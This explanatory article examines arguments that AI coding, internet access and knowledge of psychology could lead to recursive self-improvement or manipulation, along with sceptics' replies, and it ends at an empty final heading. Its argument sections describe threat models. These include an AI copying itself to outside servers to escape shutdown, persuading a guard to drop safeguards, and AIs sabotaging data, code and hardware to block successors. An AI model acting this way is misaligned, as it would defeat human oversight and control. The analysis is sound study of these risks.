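# AI capabilities argued to lead to recursive self-improvement or manipulation

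## The three capabilities and the two dangers

In April 2023, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark said on Lex Fridman's podcast that safety researchers had warned for years against teaching an AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, and letting it learn about human psychology. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He called coding "the first step towards recursive self-improvement", which roughly means that AI starts to build better AI. Learning about psychology, he said, would teach a system how to manipulate people. In the part of the interview published as *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he follows each warning by saying that developers have already ignored it.

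He used "a connection to the internet" to mean that a system could visit websites, download things on its own and talk to people. He credited the warning about psychology to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His example of the breach was the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which had learned that anger keeps users scrolling. Those algorithms, which learn about people from clicks, are a different kind of AI from chatbots such as GPT-4, which learn about people mostly from text.

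The list also varied. Later that month, Tegmark (2023) gave a written version in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, with four rules: no coding, no internet, no public API (which lets outside programmers build a model into their own software) and no arms race. Psychology was no longer listed separately but came under the internet rule, which required developers to let an AI learn only the minimum it needed and not how to manipulate people. He wrote that the industry had broken all four rules.

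### What recursive self-improvement means

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the phrase. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularising the phrase from 2001 onwards, and note that people use it inconsistently.

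Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on using such loops to make AI safer, adopts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between this process and two others. A program that changes its own code, for better or worse, is modifying itself. A program that gets better at its task while its learning algorithm stays fixed is improving itself, but not recursively. For example, a chess program that plays a million games against itself becomes much stronger at chess but no better at designing chess programs. The AI doing the work may be building an entirely new system, so "self" should not be read too literally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains it as a purely structural term for a process that refers back to itself.

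Even with that settled, people use the phrase for three situations that can occur separately.

One capability is helping with AI research, meaning the ideas, code, experiments, training and evaluation that go into better AI systems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" for all such help, from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, including loops whose gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. His early examples include researchers using AI to find a better method for training neural networks in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022.

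Recursive self-improvement can also mean that AI does all the work of AI research and development. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues further distinguish between AI research that could be automated and AI research that has been. Research becomes automatable when AI can make technological improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but a company might still keep its researchers because of regulation or slowness to change.

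Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. Roughly speaking, it requires a one per cent improvement in the technology to raise the pace of further improvement by more than one per cent.

Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Suppose an AI builds a successor 10 per cent better than itself with no human help, but each later gain is half the one before (5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on) because the easy ideas have gone. The total gain would never pass about 21 per cent, even if the loop ran forever. Acceleration can also begin while people are still doing part of the work, if AI makes them productive enough. Good treated the explosion as certain once machines could design machines, but Cunningham and colleagues object that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent it.

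Tegmark's written version uses all three meanings in one paragraph. He says the basic idea isn't new, because people have always used today's technology to build next year's. He sees the change in how few humans take part, a number that keeps shrinking until it reaches zero, and says this may cut the time for each doubling from years to weeks or hours. A critic could accept the first of these claims without accepting the last.

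### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, usually without their noticing. If a financial adviser shows a client the fees of two funds side by side and she moves her savings to the cheaper one, he has persuaded her honestly. If he gets her to sign in a hurry by falsely claiming that the offer closes at midnight, he has manipulated her.

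Researchers disagree about how manipulation relates to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the two as overlapping but not equivalent. Deciding when persuasion counts as manipulation is harder, and each of the obvious tests fails on some ordinary case.

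Some disputed cases of manipulation involve no lies. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate. The two descriptions state the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who picks her words to steer the patient has manipulated him.

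The covertness test works better for the surgeon case, since the patient probably does not notice the framing. It works poorly for guilt trips and nagging. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, but people commonly call that manipulation too. Applied to AI, the test may be too broad. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people understand so little about how many AI systems work that much of the systems' behaviour may already count as covert.

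Intent is the hardest criterion to apply to machines. Some philosophers require a manipulator to intend the manipulation, while others think recklessly pursuing an aim is enough. Carroll and colleagues suggest attributing intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they concede that there is no agreed way to check this. They distinguish intent from incentive, which a system has whenever a behaviour would raise its score in training. The social media algorithms Tegmark describes plainly had an incentive to make people angry, but it is much less clear whether they intended to, and that may not be a sensible question.

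People disagree about whether manipulation is harmful when its results are good. For example, when a government changes its organ donor form so that people are donors unless they opt out, registrations rise sharply, largely because people leave defaults alone. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would call it a harm to autonomy whatever its results. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. They argue that the process of manipulation is always harmful because it undermines a person's ability to reason, and that it may also lead to a harmful outcome. The European Union's AI Act mainly concerns the outcome.

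The dispute matters in practice because experimenters can detect that someone changed their mind far more easily than they can determine why. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have been moved by either a trick or a good argument. A large effect on such a measure is evidence that a model can persuade, but further evidence is needed to show that it manipulates.

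### A skill, a permission and a body of knowledge

Two longer lists make it easier to see what is odd about Tegmark's. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, names six "superpowers", areas in which a future AI might far outstrip people: intelligence amplification (making itself more intelligent), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, names nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, including whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself beyond its developers' control).

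All three lists include manipulation. Only Tegmark's includes ordinary coding, which he feared would lead to the ability to build better AI. The two longer lists name that ability instead. They also leave out internet access, because it is not an ability.

Coding is a skill that models can have to different degrees. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a developer cannot remove it from a finished model without training the model again, and anyone who copies the weights also gets the skill.

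Internet access is a permission, so a model can have it in one product and lack it in another without any change to its weights, and an operator can switch it off between requests. Permission to read a page that a search engine returns is much smaller than permission to log in to someone's account and send email.

Psychology is partly knowledge and partly skill, and a model could have plenty of the knowledge but little of the skill. A model that can explain loss aversion (people mind losing £10 more than they enjoy winning £10) has textbook knowledge. To use it on a particular person, the model also needs theory of mind, which is the ability to infer what another person believes, wants or feels, and a sense of what to say next.

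The three capabilities also enter a system by different routes. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers build a system in stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network an immense amount of data, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next piece of text. That text includes program code, as well as novels, quarrels, advertisements and discussions of Daniel Kahneman's work on cognitive biases, which Tegmark wanted to keep from AI. A developer could try to filter out the code, but filtering out psychology looks nearly impossible because almost everything people write shows something of how people think.

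Developers then train coding further, and much more deliberately, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Code suits this unusually well because a computer can run a program against a set of tests and give the reward automatically. There is no such test for handling people, and the nearest equivalent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Developers may teach a model some manipulation without intending to. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained on approval, clicks or watch time could do well by manipulating the people who supply them. They add that a model can also pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating the human writing in its training data.

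Internet access comes last, when developers turn the model into a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) calls this a "harness", and *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares the trained model to hands and the scaffold to a workshop. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task.

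The model accesses the internet through the scaffold. It writes a request for a web page in a set format, and the scaffold fetches the page and pastes the text into the model's input. Running code works the same way. The model writes a program, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output or the error message so the model can try again. Removing web access means deleting one tool from the scaffold, which doesn't reduce the model's programming ability or its knowledge of people.

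By late 2026 leading systems have all three capabilities. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. It also reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found Claude Mythos Preview able to work on tasks of at least 16 hours. Agents search the web, develop software and buy things online, according to Bengio and colleagues. Akbulut and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change participants' beliefs and behaviour in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

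## The case for withholding these capabilities

Tegmark gave each warning in a sentence or two and left out most of the reasoning. That reasoning comes from earlier writers, chiefly Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who were thinking about machines that did not yet exist. The warnings about the internet and psychology both rely on the same premise to explain why an AI would use its abilities against people.

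### Why almost any goal could lead to a search for power

A system that pursues a goal will usually do better with more ability and resources, and it cannot pursue the goal once someone has switched it off. Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI would therefore tend to adopt the same few subgoals, whatever goal its makers gave it. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*.

Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, uses a computer game to explain how a robot can acquire goals that nobody programmed into it. The robot's only programmed goal is to save sheep from a wolf. It can't save any more sheep after running into a bomb, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to explore, because there may be a shorter path to the pasture. If it explores thoroughly, it will find a potion that makes it faster and a gun that can shoot the wolf, so it has a reason to collect useful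 things.

The same reasoning gives stranger results for more capable machines. Tegmark argues that a superintelligence whose only goal was to play Go as well as possible would rearrange the solar system into a giant computer. A machine whose goal was to minimise harm to humanity would resist a shutdown, because it would expect people to do one another more harm without it. The exceptions are goals that don't require the machine to keep running, such as destroying itself.

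The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the survival argument fallacious in a podcast debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He points out that his iPhone does nothing to stop its battery running down and that a bee dies when it stings. He thinks people associate intelligence with dominance only because natural selection happened to produce both in humans. Russell replies that the argument concerns a particular design, which he calls the standard model, where builders give a powerful optimiser a fixed objective. He says giving the machine several goals wouldn't help unless they covered everything people care about.

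The premise therefore applies to powerful optimisers with fixed, open-ended goals, and a model that learned by predicting text is not obviously one of those. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that it could become one. They say that rewarding results that look good could teach an advanced model to deceive people for higher reward, and could also give it its own goals, which it would carry into new situations and pursue by seeking power. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the non-profit LawZero, describes another route, in which a model acquires something like a drive for self-preservation just by imitating the people who wrote its training text.

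### The argument about code

Good wrote about machines in general. Restated for software, his argument runs:

1. AI systems consist largely of software, so a machine that can write software can work on AI.
2. With enough skill, such a machine will write better AI software than its human makers can.
3. It can therefore build a successor that is better than anything people could build.
4. The successor is better still at building AI, and each round of improvement makes possible another at least as large.
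5. AI therefore goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps faster than people can react.

Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a first system that understands its own design well enough to start improving it. A program that was excellent at programming might be able to start this process even if it was poor at most other things, so coding seemed like an especially bad skill to teach.

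The argument depends mostly on the claim that each round of improvement enables another at least as large. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each step triggers fewer than one more on average and keeps growing if each triggers more than one. If an AI builds its own successors but gains half as much each time, as in the earlier example, the improvement would die out.

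Sceptics told Tegmark that large language models were unlikely to improve themselves quickly. He replied in writing that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. People became powerful by inventing printing, universities and computers, he points out, not by growing bigger brains. He adds that Einstein's brain ran on 12 watts and did better physics than GPT-4 after learning from much less data. He concludes that much better designs than language models must exist. He puts the physical limit on how much computing a given amount of matter can do at about 10<sup>33</sup> times today's level. These are good reasons to think there is plenty of room for improvement, but they reveal little about how hard the better designs are to find, which determines whether the chain reaction continues.

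Tegmark expects people to ask AI to improve itself, so the argument about code doesn't depend on the AI having a hidden wish to do so. By April 2023, people had asked GPT-4 to make self-improving AI, in one case with the aim of destroying humanity.

In *Friendly AI*, Tegmark argues that the speed of improvement matters because developers can give an AI their goals only while it is clever enough to understand them and not yet powerful enough to refuse. Children spend years at the equivalent stage with their parents, but he thinks a quickly improving AI might pass through it in days or hours.

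### The argument about the internet

The case for keeping AI offline takes the search for power as one of its premises:

1. An AI on an isolated computer can affect the world only through the people who use its output.
2. An AI with an internet connection can reach computers, money and people that its operators do not control.
3. It has a reason to do so, because resources and survival help with almost any goal.
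4. It could set itself up on outside computers and keep running there despite attempts to find and stop it.
5. Its operators could then no longer stop it by switching off their own machines.

In the podcast *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark says that nobody can suddenly enlarge a human brain, but an AI that needs more hardware could rent it in the cloud and pay with the services it provides. He also retells a joke by Yudkowsky, whose critics used to call him stupid for worrying because developers with a really strong AI would obviously keep it offline in a box where they could study it. Critics thus once cited keeping powerful AI offline as a reason not to worry, while people who were worried also called for it.

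The case depends most on the claim that an AI could keep running on outside computers despite attempts to stop it. An internet connection alone isn't enough for this. A system that can only read web pages can't rent a server, and one that can rent a server still has to copy its weights there, keep paying and avoid notice. When an interviewer asked Tegmark in October 2025 whether people could just pull the plug on a superintelligence, he said no and compared the idea to unplugging a heat-seeking missile in flight. The comparison fits a machine that has already escaped, but it doesn't explain how the machine would escape.

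### The argument about psychology

Keeping an AI offline works only while the people in charge keep it offline. The third argument is about them:

1. However well engineers isolate an AI, people still decide what to connect it to, whether to take its advice and when to switch it off.
2. An AI that knows how people reason, and where they reliably go wrong, can work out what will influence a particular person.
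3. It has a reason to influence anyone who might restrict it.
4. A skilled enough persuader can get even wary people, who know the danger, to drop a safeguard.
5. Human supervision therefore fails, and any safeguard that depends on it fails too.

Tegmark told Fridman that people had so far used AI manipulation mainly to exploit others for profit and power. He said the same skill could eventually let an AI persuade people to release it from whatever precautions they had taken.

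This argument depends most on the claim that even wary people would give in. Changing a stranger's opinion about a tax is much easier than getting an engineer to unlock a system she has orders to guard, so evidence that an AI can do the first is only weak evidence that it can do the second. But the AI might need to succeed only once, with a guard who happened to be tired or sympathetic.

If the argument is right, psychology is the most dangerous of the three subjects, because an AI that could persuade its operators to lift its restrictions could get the other capabilities from them. That would explain why Tegmark wanted psychology withheld "above all".

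### What Stuart Russell has said about psychology

Tegmark says Russell had long argued that nobody should teach AI anything about humans, especially not how to manipulate them. Russell may have said something like this in conversation, but his published position is nearly the opposite.

Stuart Russell described his proposal at length in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wants machines that serve people's preferences without ever being certain what those preferences are. The machines would infer these preferences from people's behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The evidence would include "everything we've ever written down", every film and every television broadcast.

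Such a machine would need to know a good deal of psychology, since people often fail to do what they want. Russell's example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo. A machine that took Lee to be perfectly rational would conclude from his losing moves that he wanted to lose. To avoid such mistakes, it has to know about human limits, short-sightedness, weak will and temper. Russell calls psychology, along with economics and moral philosophy, "absolutely central" to the project. Three years later, in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) repeated that the machine must take account of people's actual cognitive mechanisms.

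Russell does fear manipulation. In the 2022 essay, he worries that a machine meant to satisfy people might gradually change what they want into something easier to satisfy, and he lists this as an open problem for his own design. His standard example of existing harm is the social media algorithm, which he does not consider particularly intelligent, according to the New Statesman's report on his 2021 Reith Lectures. His remedy, proposed in a lecture described in the Hungarian government's *AI where are we now and where can we go from here*, is standards to ensure that a system dealing with users has no incentive to alter their beliefs or preferences.

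Tegmark shares Russell's worry but proposes a different remedy. He knew about Russell's approach, because *Friendly AI* describes the research centre Russell started at Berkeley and the hope that an AI could learn people's goals by observing them in life, films and books.

Withholding knowledge of people makes sense for a machine that pursues a fixed goal, as in Russell's standard model, because the machine could use that knowledge to remove obstacles. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask permission and to let them switch it off, because their objection is evidence that it was about to make a mistake. That machine needs to understand people well, so withholding the knowledge would make it worse at its job.

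### Narrow tools kept offline

Tegmark proposed instead to teach an AI everything it needed for a task such as curing cancer, but nothing about human psychology. Yudkowsky went further in March 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He said that if he could write the laws freely, he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided its developers did not train it on text from the internet and stopped before it began "talking or planning". He would drop this exception if it complicated the ban.

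A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins would qualify. It can't write software, has no connection through which to gather resources, and knows nothing about the people who run it, so none of the three arguments applies. But such a program would miss a lot of useful science. Much of what people know about cancer is in papers and case notes, and a model that reads them also learns about people, as it would from other writing. Following Yudkowsky's rule means accepting that loss. Tegmark's rule, that an AI should learn only the minimum it needs, doesn't specify how much an AI needs to read to do cancer research.

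Russell rejects the idea that specialised tools are safe, which makes him an awkward authority for this proposal. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, he recalls that Yann LeCun, then at AT&T, was working on a narrow tool, a system to read cheques. To build it, LeCun invented convolutional neural networks, a general technique that later transformed image and speech recognition. Russell also argues that many tools work only as agents. For example, a robot that cleans the house and looks after the dog has to perceive what is happening and choose what to do.

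The method behind LeCun's cheque reader spread, although the cheque reader itself never became dangerous. A rule limiting what each finished system may know would not have stopped that spread. Keeping AI narrow would also require restricting research on general methods, which brings the proposal closer to Yudkowsky's ban.

Recent statements from this camp are mostly about banning superintelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to its development. Tegmark took a similar position that October in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, where he discussed a public statement calling for a ban until experts agree that it can be developed safely. He still prefers tools that people can control, for curing cancer or preventing traffic accidents, and he cites human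 cloning as a profitable technology that societies chose to forbid.

A year later, in an interview with the physicist Brian Keating, Tegmark described superintelligent AI as a new species. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report of the interview, *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), he argued that AI can already copy itself and that robots could one day clear land and build the factories that make more robots. He imagined such robots deciding to cover California with data centres and treating residents who object as an obstacle. In both interviews he argued against superintelligence as a whole and did not list particular skills to withhold.

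Some people building these systems now share part of the worry. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Wang criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and urged the industry to leave its default path, but he still wants to build technology that gives people more power over their lives.

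## The case that these capabilities are not dangerous steps

All three arguments for withholding these capabilities end with a machine becoming far more capable than the people who built it. Sceptics mostly accept that AI can write code, use the web and influence people, but they doubt that these abilities lead to the outcome Tegmark fears. Some also think that withholding them would do more harm than good.

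### Limits outside the machine

François Chollet, creator of the neural network library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks a brain is intelligent only in combination with a body, tools and a culture. He credits AI researchers' continuing improvement to their shared tools and knowledge, since their brains have not changed. A better artificial brain would therefore speed up only one part of a large process. In the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that people can accelerate any kind of problem-solving, but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science, where he reckons that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

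Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet had cited a theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied that the average includes worlds without any patterns, and that our world has many patterns.

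Yudkowsky uses a coin that may be biased to illustrate how one way of reasoning can be more general than another. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so four heads and no tails give 5/6. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, no rule could predict better than guessing. With real coins, the rule's estimate approaches whatever bias the coin has, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73 per cent heads. Yudkowsky sees no reason why human reasoning should be the most general kind possible.

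One argument for rapid self-improvement is based on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human in three days by playing against itself. But it played those games in a computer simulation that applied the rules and determined the winner. Most sciences have no such simulator. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but can be slow and expensive.

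Yudkowsky allows for bottlenecks. He guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous speed-up. Chollet gives good reasons to expect bottlenecks but little reason to think they are severe enough to prevent a speed-up of that size. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees with Chollet that science has not accelerated lately, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he doesn't expect to slow a single AI.

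In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though they transformed the world. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, but they argue that a new ability changes little until companies build products with it, users learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

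In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the example of self-driving cars. Developers can learn from failures on real roads only after they happen, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

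Their critics at the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. They think the resulting models will be so capable that any list of things AI can't do will be irrelevant. Because this is a forecast, it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the loop will happen.

The argument is weaker for AI research. Hospitals and airports adopt AI slowly, but AI research happens inside AI companies, which can adopt their own tools at once. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. It wrote less than 5 per cent before the preview of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Slow institutions would also do little to hold back an AI that had copied itself to rented servers, since it wouldn't need anyone to adopt it. Narayanan and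 Kapoor address that danger separately, arguing that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are wrong. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be mistaken if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that few tasks expose human limitations as badly as chess does, and that people will have AI tools of their own. Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, objects that evolution had no reason to bring human abilities to their maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools than on biology. This is a fair reply about trained persuaders, but it is less reassuring about the tired guard in the argument for withholding psychology, because an AI could persuade that particular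 person without outperforming the best human persuaders.

### Who is improving what

Another objection is that "self-improvement" is the wrong name for engineers using a tool to improve their company's product. The newsletter writer billshope1 argues in *RSI for AI* that a loop that needs a human to close it is not recursive, and calls it "human-directed acceleration". *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that many observers made a similar point after Anthropic's report on its coding. The company's agents respond to engineers who organise, direct and evaluate the work, and are far from running the whole effort themselves. Chollet pointed out in 2017 that better manufacturing robots help to manufacture better robots, and nobody expects robots to explode in ability as a result.

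In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) questions what the "self" in self-improvement is and argues that a system can improve without people only if it has a way to determine which changes are better. Computers can check answers in code and mathematics, and he credits training on checkable tasks with much of the recent progress. He doesn't think a model can yet judge the other parts of its own design equally well. He also expects many copies of one model, left alone, to converge on the same ideas.

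His main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

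The agents handled the engineering well, debugging their machines and running hundreds of experiments without help. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked data sets, dropped those ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

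Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The researchers repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But the models tested date from mid-2026, and the team planned further tests with newer ones. The researchers also say that nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents are already good at the work that produces it.

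One result may count against Salvaggio's argument. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. If models can judge research that reliably, developers could train on those judgements and supply the signal he thinks is missing. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer may reject papers regardless of their quality.

The objection about names holds for most of what companies now call self-improvement. It doesn't resolve Tegmark's worry about speed, because engineers directing AI could still make each improvement faster than the last. The human role does provide a chance to stop, but companies have an obvious reason to reduce that role once people become the slowest part of the process.

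### Why an AI might not want a better successor

The law professor Peter Salib accepts almost all of the standard case for danger and turns it against self-improvement. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A more capable AI with different goals is a threat to a less capable AI, just as it is to people.
2. An AI that improves itself or builds a successor cannot be sure that the result will share its goals.
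3. An AI able to do this will probably recognise the danger before it knows how to prevent it.
4. It will therefore refuse to improve itself until it can align the improved version, meaning make sure that it has the same goals.
5. The first few AIs in this position could cooperate to hold back, perhaps more easily than people can.

When he writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it would act as if it did.

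Salib argues that an AI may not be able to get round the second step by giving its successor a copy of its own objective, because the objective its makers wrote may not be what the AI actually pursues. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key earned more reward. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake. To pass on a goal like that, an AI would first have to find it among billions of numbers in its own network, a problem people haven't solved.

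For the third step, he argues that seeing the danger is easier than building better AI, which is easier than aligning it. He notes that anyone who has watched *Terminator 2* can grasp the danger, while few people can advance AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs have a say in it.

AI systems may not have a choice about whether to improve AI. Companies already direct models to work on AI, and in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, as Kirgis and colleagues note. If a model refused such work, its developer could retrain it or use another. Salib, who predicts that AI will not want to improve itself, concedes that people could push AI past human level. He also excludes tools that have no awareness of their own goals, though he calls their use to improve AI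 a serious danger. Continued progress since 2024 therefore does little to test his prediction, because people have been directing the work.

The argument also fails if an AI can align its successor. Salib accepts this but finds it reassuring, because if alignment were easy, people would probably solve it soon too. But they might not solve it first. An AI might also avoid the full problem by making one small change at a time, comparing itself with an older copy and undoing anything it disliked. If it expected people to replace it anyway, it might prefer a successor of its own design, even an imperfect one.

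Even if Salib is right, his conclusion is not very reassuring. He suggests that AIs might prevent people from building better systems by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code and damaging their hardware. An AI that did this would already be out of its developers' control. Readers who doubt that AI will have stubborn goals of its own also have no reason to expect it to refuse to improve itself. His argument works best as a reply to people who think any capable AI would improve itself as soon as it could.

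### Learning from release

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a February 2023 essay, two months before Tegmark's podcast, that developers should release AI gradually. He wrote that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology, experience its good and bad sides, adapt the economy and make rules. They would not get this chance if developers kept AI private until it was very powerful. His position conflicts with Tegmark's written rules, one of which forbids a public API.

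Experience gives Altman some support. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened by 2025. Such effects depend on how millions of people use a system, so a laboratory would probably have missed them. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for making society more resilient instead of restricting releases. They also discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for Altman too, because learning about a risk does little good if nobody acts on it.

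Releases are also less gradual than they used to be. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people adopted the internet slowly, as it got cheaper and they tried it at work or at a friend's house, whereas a new AI ability can reach hundreds of millions of users at once. And people can learn from a failure only if they can recover from it. A developer can change a chatbot that has harmed users by flattering them, but Tegmark is worried about a system that nobody can recall.

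Altman's argument also requires companies to release the systems that matter most. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. The paper gives two different counts. In the summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for themselves, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal. The most common reasons for expecting this were that release would help competitors and that computing power is scarce. Some participants thought companies would have to release the models because they need revenue. If companies do keep them internal, the public will be practising on weaker systems than the ones doing AI research.

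### What withholding would cost

Each of the three capabilities is useful. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic shipped more than 800 fixes to its API, which its engineers estimated would have taken people four years without AI. Internet access let the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues search the research literature, and the experts who failed the agents' papers were impressed by the results. Knowledge of people is useful because a system that serves them has to understand what they want.

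Further progress could bring larger gains. Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to bring great benefits in science and healthcare, but also to increase the risk of losing control. *RSI Is the New AGI* ends by calling for regulation of dangerous applications and for improving the underlying technology as fast as possible, on the grounds that exaggerated fears will deprive people of real benefits.

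The strength of this objection depends on whether people could get the same benefits more safely. They often could with restricted internet access, since an agent that can only read web pages can still review the literature. Coding and knowledge of people are harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts. For example, a model that can repair an API can also work on the software that trains its successor. Withholding either capability would sacrifice far more of the benefits than restricting internet access would, but regulating only the applications would leave the skill in the model.

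### How AI researchers divide

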